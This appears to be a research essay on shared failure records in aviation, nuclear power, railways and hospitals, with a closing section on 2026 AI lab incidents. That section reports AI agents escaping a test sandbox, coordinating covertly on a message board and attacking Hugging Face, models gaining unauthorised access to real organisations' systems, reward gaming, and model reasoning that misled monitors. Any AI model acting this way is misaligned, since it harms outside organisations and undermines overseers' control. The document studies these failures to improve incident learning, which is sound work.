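| INPO | Events that plants share and INPO considers significant for others | The plant stays named | Every plant to which the recommendations in its most serious notices apply |

The last column matters most when the central body has correctly identified a hazard. ASRS had identified the danger of flying behind a Boeing 757 but could only pass the warning on. INPO can demand a response, which makes a plant less likely to overlook a warning. But answering takes staff time at every plant, so INPO has to reserve this requirement for a few events. If ASRS had required every airline to answer each of the 36 alerts it issued in February 2026, many of the replies would have been about airports those airlines never used.

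Even an organisation with both data and authority can fail to act. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there. Local controllers had also raised concerns and made recommendations, but the FAA had not analysed the risk well enough or corrected it in time.

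Gizmodo reports that the investigators identified 15,214 close encounters, 85 of them serious, and that reviewers had examined them one at a time. A reviewer looking at one encounter could conclude that the aircraft had passed safely, but together the encounters indicated that a helicopter route was too close to the runway's approach path. The staff at Davis-Besse had made a similar mistake with the clogged filters. In both cases, people recorded individual events, but nobody with enough authority asked what they had in common.

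The Washington case also shows that pooled data can lack records from one of the operators involved. The NTSB found that the Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters near major airports, and took only a limited part in safety reporting systems. Helicopters routinely flew above their permitted altitude, but the Army did not identify the hazard through its own safety system. The FAA could have seen the close encounters in its data, but the Army lacked records that would have helped it correct how its pilots flew.

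### Confidentiality and useful detail

ASRS depends on a promise not to expose its reporters, which the FAA says NASA has never broken. To keep that promise, ASRS removes details that could matter, including those that would show which airline has a problem. It also removes the strip that identifies the reporter. Analysts can call the reporter before then, but if someone notices a pattern two years later, they can no longer ask the reporter about it.

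Deciding what to remove also takes expertise. If a report concerns the only aircraft of its type at a small airport, the type and the airport together may identify the pilot, but the hazard may exist only for that type at that airport. ASRS therefore has experienced analysts remove identifying details case by case, to protect the people involved while keeping the safety content, as NASA (2021) explained in a presentation. A program that only deleted names would be cheaper, but it could leave this pilot identifiable.

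The nuclear industry keeps more detail by restricting who can read it. Partly because INPO's system is closed to the public, its notices can name the plant, and the industry can attach contact names to what it circulates so that readers know whom to call. By contrast, anyone can search the ASRS database because it contains no names, so its records can reach readers its designers never thought of.

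An airline's own programme avoids some of this trade-off by limiting punishment instead of hiding the reporter's identity. The committee knows who the crew are, so it can ask them follow-up questions, and they can answer truthfully because they know roughly what the FAA will do. But the protection encourages honest reports only as far as the crew trust the committee, which includes the airline's managers as well as the FAA.

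Reporters' fears also depend on where they work. Tamuz contrasts two medical systems modelled on ASRS. Doctors at hospitals for American military veterans faced less danger of being sued than doctors elsewhere. The designers of a Denver system for doctors in ordinary practice worried that lawyers might obtain its records, so they looked for ways to prevent even a serial number from linking a report to a particular error. If they had copied the veterans' system without that protection, Denver doctors might have filed far fewer reports.

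Like individuals, organisations need this kind of confidence. An airline may hesitate to share data if competitors or journalists could use the data to make it look unsafe. ASIAS therefore keeps each member's data from the other members. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes a recent FAA order that generally exempts information shared voluntarily through a national aviation safety partnership from public-records requests. The order does not protect information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. It may make companies more willing to share data, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the FAA ignored a warning.

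Automatic data collection depends less on trust than voluntary reporting does, but it still requires some. Flight recorders collect data without any promise of immunity to crews, and the number of events they capture doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. But the airline still has to agree to share the data, and pilots' unions helped negotiate the terms because the recordings could be used to discipline crews. The recordings also don't show what a crew misunderstood. For Flight 514, they would have shown the descent but not the captain's reason for it.

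## Do shared failure records reduce accidents?

US airlines have far fewer accidents than they did in the 1950s, but the timing of the decline doesn't show whether the shared reporting system, which opened in 1976, helped. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces accident rates for twelve large airlines. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60, 9.1 in 1971–75 and 3.8 in 1981–86, so about three quarters of its improvement came before the system opened. At TWA, most of the improvement came afterwards. Aircraft and weather forecasts also improved throughout this period.

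Measuring the effect of a shared record would require comparing similar teams or companies with and without one over the same years, and counting accidents in a way the record could not affect. No study of accident rates appears to have done this. The closest research, including a study published in 2025, examines whether organisations have fewer accidents after they or others in their industry experience failures.

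### Rocket launches

Orbital launches suit this research because they fail fairly often. The failures are also hard to conceal, as the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Desai related the outcome of each launch to the number of previous successes and failures at the same organisation. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Of these, 426 failed, or about one in eleven.

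Madsen and Desai concluded that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and retained the lessons from failures longer. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and how much experience they already had.

This seems to conflict with the industry's overall record. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports a failure rate above 5% per launch, with no significant improvement in fifty years. The two findings could both be true if experienced organisations improve while newcomers and new rockets keep pushing the average failure rate back up. In that case, newcomers are probably benefiting little from what others have learned.

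*Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010) reports Desai's advice to analyse small failures and near misses, avoid stigmatising the people involved, and share the information openly. This advice is sensible but goes beyond the evidence, because an analysis of launch outcomes can't show whether organisations that shared more had fewer failures.

### Airlines with varied failures

Haunschild and Sullivan asked whether airlines learn more from failures with many different causes or from failures of one kind. They studied all 1,346 accidents and serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Two people read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds.

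They measured variety with an index, −Σ P ln P, where P is the share of causes in each category. An airline whose failures all had the same cause scores 0, and one whose failures were split equally among four causes scores 1.39. For each year, they compared an airline's accident and incident rate with its failures over the previous three years, giving recent ones more weight. They adjusted for the airline's size, age and profits, among other things.

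Airlines whose past failures had more varied causes later had lower rates of accidents and incidents. The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. An airline with one standard deviation more variety in causes across events had a rate about 1.66 lower. Variety within single events had a smaller effect, of about 0.88. One standard deviation more past failures lowered the rate by only about 0.2.

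An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety might help. One airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked for what they had in common. It had made on-time departure a key goal, and both the pilot and the mechanics had been in a hurry. If the flight crews and the mechanics had each kept their own record, neither record would have contained both accidents.

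This seems to favour pooling, because a central record contains more varied failures than any one team's. But variety helped mainly specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. The large major airlines, which had the most mixed fleets, did not benefit. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex organisations are more political and compartmentalised, which makes it harder for them to use complicated information. The large airlines may also have had enough variety already, since the generalist half of the sample had an average variety score of 3.63, compared with 0.69 for the specialist half. An organisation with dozens of teams probably has more in common with a large major airline than with a small specialist one.

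The effects of the number and variety of failures are also hard to separate. Airlines with more failures tended to have more varied ones (correlation 0.82), so the estimated effect of each depends heavily on the statistical model.

Airlines that had more failures from a particular cause did not go on to have fewer from that cause, except in accidents that had only one cause. When two or three causes combined to produce an accident, having had the same combination before made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for records that only note what went wrong, because the airlines had experienced these failures themselves and still repeated them.

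Generalist airlines seemed to learn from the rest of the industry. Their accident rates fell as the total miles flown by all airlines rose, while specialists' rates did not. However, total miles rise every year, so the fall could also reflect better technology, new regulations or anything else that improved over time, as the researchers acknowledge. Their measure also can't show whether an airline ever read another airline's report.

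### Railways and other companies' accidents

Railway researchers have come closer to testing how companies learn from each other's accidents. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far above or below the level it considered acceptable, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads.

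A company that is performing about as it expects seems to look mainly at its own operations. If teams behave the same way, they will pay the least attention to a shared record when everything seems normal, which is when a warning from elsewhere would be most useful.

In *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to the same industry and period. They distinguished four ways a railroad can learn from accidents: analysing its own, imitating how other railroads responded to theirs, adopting an outside agency's recommendations about a specific accident, and complying with new regulations based on patterns across the industry. They found that railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own, and that they did so through outside recommendations and regulation. They concluded that records held by third parties are key to learning from failure.

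This is the best evidence here for a central record, but it also suggests that someone has to act on what the record contains. The agencies that held the railway records also investigated accidents, recommended changes and could bring about new rules. The study can't separate the benefit of storing reports from that of this other work, so a company that only stored reports might benefit much less. Companies may also ignore good advice. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways had recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them when its Concorde crashed in 2000.

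### Finding learning in random data

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a common method of measuring learning can indicate learning where there is none. The paper lists the launch, airline and railway studies among those that use similar methods.

The method estimates how an organisation's running totals of successes and failures each affect the chance that its next attempt will fail. The researchers tried it on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. In one set of random data, the method estimated that each past failure cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points. The result was statistically significant, even though a 1% chance cannot fall by that much. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 1,000 sets of random data, most of the results were also significant.

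Part of the explanation is how the totals grow. In the series of attempts after an organisation's second failure, up to and including its third, every attempt succeeds except the last. The failure therefore always comes when the total of successes is at its highest for that series, which makes successes appear to lead to failure. To fit the overall failure rate, the estimate then has to show past failures as preventing new ones.

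Running totals also drift instead of varying around a stable average. The usual significance tests assume a stable average, so they produce too many false positives.

The researchers then applied the method to American liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. Centres seemed to learn from these deaths, but the apparent effect doubled when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones.

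They also ran a simpler test of whether a death within a day of a transplant changed the risk for the next patient at the same centre. Across more than 111,000 transplants, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.8 percentage points higher after such a death, compared with an average risk of just over 1%. The estimate is uncertain, but learning would be expected to lower the risk. Earlier deaths, up to ten transplants back, made no clear difference.

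This test can detect only fast learning. Transplants at a centre were about nine days apart on average, so ten of them took about three months. If a hospital reviewed a death and changed its training a year later, the test would show no learning, although written records might work this way.

The paper does not claim to refute the earlier studies, which all varied the method in some way. Haunschild and Sullivan, for example, counted failures over three years instead of keeping a running total, which should reduce the drift. Their main finding also concerned the variety of failures rather than the number. The launch study is more vulnerable to the drift because it used running totals of both successes and failures.

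### Experience is not the same as a record

Even sound estimates of this kind would measure the effect of experience, which an organisation can learn from without keeping records. After a crash, an airline may retrain its pilots, replace a manager or come under pressure from its insurer, and its accident rate may then fall even if nobody uses a database. An airline with an excellent database might have few accidents to record, and these studies would count it as having little experience to learn from.

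News of accidents also spreads more widely than news of near misses. Everyone in the industry hears about a plane crash or a failed launch, and official investigators publish what they find, so a shared record adds relatively little to what people already know. It could add much more for a near miss that nobody outside one department would otherwise hear about. On the other hand, people pay attention to a crash but may overlook one entry among thousands. The studies can't show which of these differences matters more, so their effect sizes can't be used to estimate how many accidents a new record would prevent.

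They do show that other organisations' failures can be useful, at least when someone turns them into recommendations. Sharing failures therefore plausibly helps, but a record could still fail to help people, as NASA's failed to help most of its managers.

### Hospitals and the meaning of more reports

Hospitals file many more reports than airlines or railways have accidents, which might make the effect of a record easier to measure. In England's health service, hospital staff reported to a local system that fed a national one. Reports to the national system rose by 15.8% in the year to spring 2015.

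As with the rise at Médecins Sans Frontières, staff may simply have become more willing to report. The number of reports is the number of failures multiplied by the share that people report:

reports = failures × share reported

If staff reported half of all failures in the first year, an increase in that share to 58% would explain the whole rise, with no change in safety. Failures could even have fallen by 10% if the share reported had risen to 64%. The total alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

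A successful failure record may receive more reports over time, because nurses who see a report lead to a safer infusion pump have more reason to file the next one. If managers treat fewer reports as a sign of safety, staff can lower the count by not reporting failures.

In 2016, Carl Macrae, a British safety researcher, argued that health services had put too much effort into collecting and counting reports and too little into investigating the risks those reports revealed. If he is right, a better measure would be how many hazards the reports helped hospitals find and remove, though that takes far more work than counting reports.

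England has since replaced the national system with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service. Comparing the number of reports before and after the change would not show which system made care safer, because staff may report different things through the new one. There is also no obvious comparison group, since a national system is meant to include every hospital.

Changes in recording also make aviation data hard to compare over time. Haunschild and Sullivan started their study in 1983 because accident reporting changed that year. In 1984 the FAA introduced computerised surveillance, and the number of reported incidents rose substantially. Haunschild and Sullivan therefore analysed incidents separately from accidents, which are difficult to hide, and found that variety in the causes of past events helped reduce both. But they could not tell whether a fall in recorded pilot errors meant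 that pilots were making fewer mistakes or that investigators had become less inclined to blame them.

The best solution is to measure something that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. The liver transplant study took dates of death from an official register, so surgeons could not improve the figures by failing to report a death. Most near misses aren't recorded in a register like this, but a hospital could count them by having reviewers read a random sample of patients' notes every year, using the same definitions, whether or not anyone had filed a report.

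### How an organisation could measure the effect

An organisation can measure the effect of a new shared record by giving teams access to it in stages. If it has twelve teams, for example, all of them send in reports from the start, but none can read the record for the first quarter. Three teams chosen by lot then get access, and three more get it each quarter until all twelve have it.

Each quarter, the organisation compares teams that have access to the record with teams still waiting for it. New equipment or a busy season would affect both groups, so the organisation would not mistake those effects for the record's. Choosing the teams at random matters because keen teams would otherwise volunteer first, and they might have improved without the record.

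Since every team reports from the start, this design measures the effect of reading the record separately from the effect of contributing to it. The organisation could later introduce a duty to respond to serious reports in the same staggered way, to test whether it has any further effect. Withholding urgent warnings from the waiting teams would be unethical, so the test could cover only ordinary access to the record. Engineers also talk to each other, so the waiting teams might learn some of what the record contains, which would make it look less useful than it was.

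Such a test would be slow because accidents are rare. Suppose that each team has one serious failure every five years and that access to the records halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the organisation would need to observe each group for about 230 team-years. It would expect about 46 failures in the group without access and 23 in the group with it. With six teams in each group, this would take nearly 40 years.

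If near misses are 20 times as common and access to the record halves them too, about two years would be enough. These figures are for teams that are alike and whose failures are independent, so a real organisation would need longer. The five quarters in the example would give only a rough answer. The count of near misses would also have to come from automatic logs or independent reviewers, because access to the record could encourage teams to report more of them.

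*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* suggests a way to make better use of the data, which is to test whether a particular practice strengthens the link between past failures and later performance. For a shared record, the calculation could be:

failure rate = a + b × E + c × R + d × (E × R)

Here E is the number of failures other teams had in the past year, and R is 1 if the team can read the record and 0 if it can't. b measures how a team's failure rate changes after failures elsewhere when it can't read the record, and d measures how access alters that change. If the record helps teams learn from each other, d should be negative. Counting only the past year avoids the problem with running totals.

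If the test finds no effect, the lessons may be wrong. Fosshage lists several ways investigations go astray, such as choosing evidence that fits an existing theory or that would help in an expected lawsuit. The lessons may also be good, but people may not read them, or may read them and change nothing. The organisation could check for each of these problems by having experts review a sample of entries, logging which entries people open, and asking teams what they changed as a result.

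Exercises could give a faster answer. Each team could work through a disguised version of a failure that another team had already reported, and observers could count how many teams recognised it in time. A team that recognises a failure in an exercise might still miss it on a busy day, but if teams with access to the record did no better than teams without it, the record probably wouldn't prevent many real accidents.

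## What did the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show about scattered warnings?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the third did not know what colleagues had noticed earlier.

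### Three warnings at OpenAI

A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes what its staff had seen. OpenAI had meant most agents to work alone during training and testing, but in May some agents in training began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software. One note asked for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, until the server had become a message board. Some agents also gained internet access that OpenAI had not given them.

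Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

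The agents kept using the server so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Rebuilding the server happened to erase the board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new board, which they used from 11 July to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face.

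The loss of the first warning is fairly easy to explain, because the team that noticed the board in May may have had little contact with the people who later handled security alerts. The loss of the second is harder to explain, because the people who received it were already responding to incidents. Only eight days later, the leaders of the next response did not know what the earlier responders had found. Information can evidently get lost within one function as well as between teams.

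Not knowing the history also affected the repair. The July responders treated the problem as a compromised server and fixed the server. But the agents that set up the new board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to this model and found that unauthorised communication had become more common as the run went on. Fixing the server therefore closed one route but didn't change the model's tendency to look for others. Anyone who knew what the team had seen in May would have had more reason to investigate what the model had learned.

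OpenAI also took several days to connect its records with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Both companies had also come across the same outside account. A summary without these details would have been safer to circulate, but it could not have shown that the two companies were investigating the same event.

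The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts its on-call staff dealt with that summer. Letting the test continue was an understandable mistake if they saw dozens a week and nearly all were harmless, but it is harder to excuse if such alerts were rare.

### What OpenAI decided to centralise

In the technical report, OpenAI says that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, says "should have". That wording means that something in the organisation needs repair, whereas "could have" leaves open the possibility that everyone acted reasonably on what they knew. The blog post supports the stronger wording, since it mentions the late-May observation in the same sentence as "should have" and lists weaknesses in escalating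 early warnings among the causes of the incident.

OpenAI's remedy is to "centralize and standardize" its incident response. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, to its existing response plan. Severity levels, which OpenAI was still developing in August, will determine what staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will also specify which teams must take part, because misaligned behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and who has the authority to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

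Some changes were already in place. Automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning and actions now page staff at any hour. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors before testing them on the old transcripts. Even if the estimate is right, better escalation could have gained far more time than better detection, because an internal team had noticed the message board more than six weeks before the breach.

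### Would a shared record have been enough?

OpenAI is centralising its incident response, but its list of changes to that response does not include a searchable record of past failures. Such a record might still have helped in different ways at each stage.

| Warning | With a shared record but no duty to escalate | With a duty to escalate but no shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | The team could have logged what it saw, but nobody would have had to read it | Somebody with authority over the training runs would have heard more than six weeks before the breach |
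| 27 June | Responders could have found the May entry if they had searched | A senior person would have decided whether the test should continue, two weeks before the breach |
| 5–6 July | Leaders could have found both earlier warnings by searching for the server's name | Leaders would probably have known already |

The record would have been most useful in July, when the leaders did not know a basic fact that some colleagues knew. It would have helped less on 27 June, because the responders already knew about the message board. They could have learned from the May entry that the behaviour had lasted a month and had appeared in training as well as testing, which might have changed their minds. But people rarely search for precedents for an alert they consider minor.

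A duty to escalate would not have depended on anyone searching, so it was probably the more important missing part, much as it was at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island. But somebody has to decide in advance what triggers it. OpenAI's list of triggers includes unauthorised coordination between agents now that it has caused an incident. A list written in April might not have included it, and the May team could then have followed every rule and told nobody about the notes. By contrast, a record can preserve an odd event that fits no category, so that a later reader can work out what it meant. A broader rule, such as escalating anything that crosses a boundary meant to contain a model, would have covered the forbidden internet access but produced more false alarms.

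Anthropic handled an early warning more successfully. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The company took this as evidence that the model was learning to win rewards without properly doing its tasks. It discarded three days of training and changed the tasks before resuming. The notes were probably no more alarming at first sight than an agent's request for a missing file, but they led to a decision about the training run. Companies have more reason to publish successes like this than warnings they overlooked, so this case can't show how reliably Anthropic escalates warnings.

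### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are logs of what each agent wrote and did. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

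The investigators did not examine who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI's response and the earlier incidents during training were outside their scope. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published or check its claims, so the account of the three warnings depends on OpenAI's own statements. Agent transcripts could not have shown why a warning went no further, because finding that out requires interviewing staff and reading the messages they sent each other. OpenAI says it is still reviewing this part of its response.

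Soon after the break-in became public, METR had urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

The investigators also had trouble getting a complete set of transcripts. After they described the gaps in a private draft, OpenAI invited them back in mid-August and gave them a broader set. Wijk and colleagues say even that set was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity.

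### How Anthropic missed a fourth incident

OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

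Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments it was using. Neither company knew this until the search. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in storage for about three months. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. It had kept a good record but did not search it for this kind of failure until another company's disclosure prompted it to.

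The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic explains in a later assessment of the incidents that it had relied on AI agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. One of these tests contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

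Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These transcripts came from training and from many kinds of test besides cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

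The fourth incident shows why a search needs a complete inventory. The chance of finding an incident depends on two things:

chance of finding it = chance that the search includes its transcript × chance that the search recognises it

The fourth incident was not among the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched, so reading those runs more carefully could not have found it. Anthropic had tried to search the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents happened because people were wrong about which tests had internet access, so their beliefs were a poor guide to which runs to search.

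A useful inventory would list every test environment, who built it, where its transcripts are and when somebody last checked its connection. Anthropic could then have compared the list with what it had searched and seen that it had missed a set of transcripts. Without an inventory, the company can say only that it found three incidents in the places it searched.

The wider search got around this problem by including far more transcripts than seemed necessary. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a method that recognised only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, and incidents elsewhere could look different.

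A transcript can also mislead its reader. In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcript, they missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Anthropic's first explanation relied on the models' reasoning as well. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed they were attacking simulated targets. After more tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims. If a lessons database had closed the case in July, it would still list an open connection as the main cause. Failure records therefore need a way to reopen entries.

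Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. This access would allow METR to ask whether anyone had noticed the open connection earlier. The investigators at OpenAI had no mandate to ask a similar question about the May warning.

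METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents yet, but it has published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of a report that Anthropic published in August, and relies on that report alone. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the review questions the methods but agrees that the risk is low. In November, METR also published a study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the study is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

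### A failure that left no log

The same Risk Report disclosed a failure that nobody could have found in the logs. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped someone with dangerous intentions.

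A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests, so for eleven months there was nothing to enter in any central or local record. An empty log can mean that nobody has made a dangerous request or that the logging is not working. To find out which, somebody has to send a test request that the filter should catch.

Anthropic could check what happened only because it still had the raw conversations. It used a Claude model to read everything the contractors and other users had written in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful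 and legitimate uses.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the world, but says the discovery makes it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a sensible conclusion, because the company's previous Risk Report, in February, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk at all. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. As with the fourth incident, the underlying problem was an incomplete list of places to check.

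Other developers could have the same kind of gap, and Anthropic says it discloses these failures partly to prompt them to check for it. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have no such gaps, may not have looked, or may not have published what they found.

Anthropic also needed an outside tip to discover another failure on the contractor platforms. In April 2026, it learned that a few contractors had used a flaw to get unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview. The route had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It had found the first three test incidents after OpenAI's disclosure, and the fourth because it had to prepare transcripts for METR. In each case, Anthropic acted quickly once someone outside the company gave it a reason to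 look.

Anthropic has also tried using AI to compare an official account with scattered internal records. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft section of the Risk Report left out or misrepresented what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and found the section largely faithful, but it criticized one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident when it could have published an outline. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. This resembles searching a federated record, since the material stayed where its owners kept it. But the model was reviewing an assessment of Anthropic's own models, and a reader who saw only the result could not tell what the review had missed.

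### One specification for every training environment

In April, before it knew about any of the test incidents, Anthropic centralised its safety work on training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for succeeding. If a task is broken or easy to cheat on, the model can learn to cheat. Anthropic says that by spring its staff were creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they are thinking.

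The company therefore froze all changes to its model training environments for roughly a month. Central teams rebuilt the underlying software and agreed on a specification that every environment had to meet. Each environment's owners tested and repaired it. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another training run.

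This division of work was sensible because the owners knew how their tasks were supposed to function, while the central teams could apply the same standard to everyone. The certification requirement also meant that no one at Anthropic had to remember to look up a lesson, because an environment that failed could not go back into use until it was repaired. NASA's project managers, by contrast, could search the lessons database, find nothing useful and carry on.

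It is harder to establish whether the freeze made the models safer. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, whereas the publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that training on many flawed environments can do serious harm, but it does not show how much harm the flawed environments in the normal mix would have done. Anthropic says only that it suspects its quality control may have prevented worse incidents.

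The new process also depended on human reviewers, who Anthropic found had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. This left faulty environments in training for longer, and Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. The on-call staff at OpenAI made a similar judgement on 27 June, when they correctly identified what the agents were doing and decided the test could continue.

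The freeze covered only training environments. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built, and the company had not monitored those tests closely enough. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a common set of practices. By default, the tests should have no internet access, and the partner should verify this before each one begins.

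## Which of these practices suit an AI lab?

The aviation and nuclear power industries built their failure records around machines that change slowly and that engineers mostly understand. AI systems change faster and engineers understand them less well, but a lab can do some things an airline can't, such as replaying the same failure hundreds of times. How well a practice suits a lab therefore depends on whether it needs slow-changing machines, engineers who understand them, or failures that can be replayed.

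### How a lab differs from an airline or a reactor

Lessons go out of date faster at an AI lab. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was still a good guide to the accident at Three Mile Island 18 months later, because the reactors came from the same maker and worked the same way. A lab may train several models in that time, and a new model may not use the old one's tricks or may find better ones. If each new model made 30% of the lessons about model behaviour obsolete, only 34% (0.7³) would still apply after three new models. Lessons about servers and network connections should last longer; if each new model made 5% of them obsolete, 86% would still apply after three. A lab should therefore record which model and software version each lesson came from, and review lessons about model behaviour early and often.

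Machines also generate far more reports than people do. ASRS took fifty years to collect about 2.3 million reports, whereas a single Anthropic search for signs of internet access flagged four times as many transcripts. A lab needs software to group alerts with the same cause into one incident before a person looks at them. It makes sense to put the incidents in the shared record and leave the raw alerts in the logs. But the software can group alerts incorrectly. If software had grouped the first note between OpenAI's agents with thousands of harmless file requests, probably nobody would have read the note.

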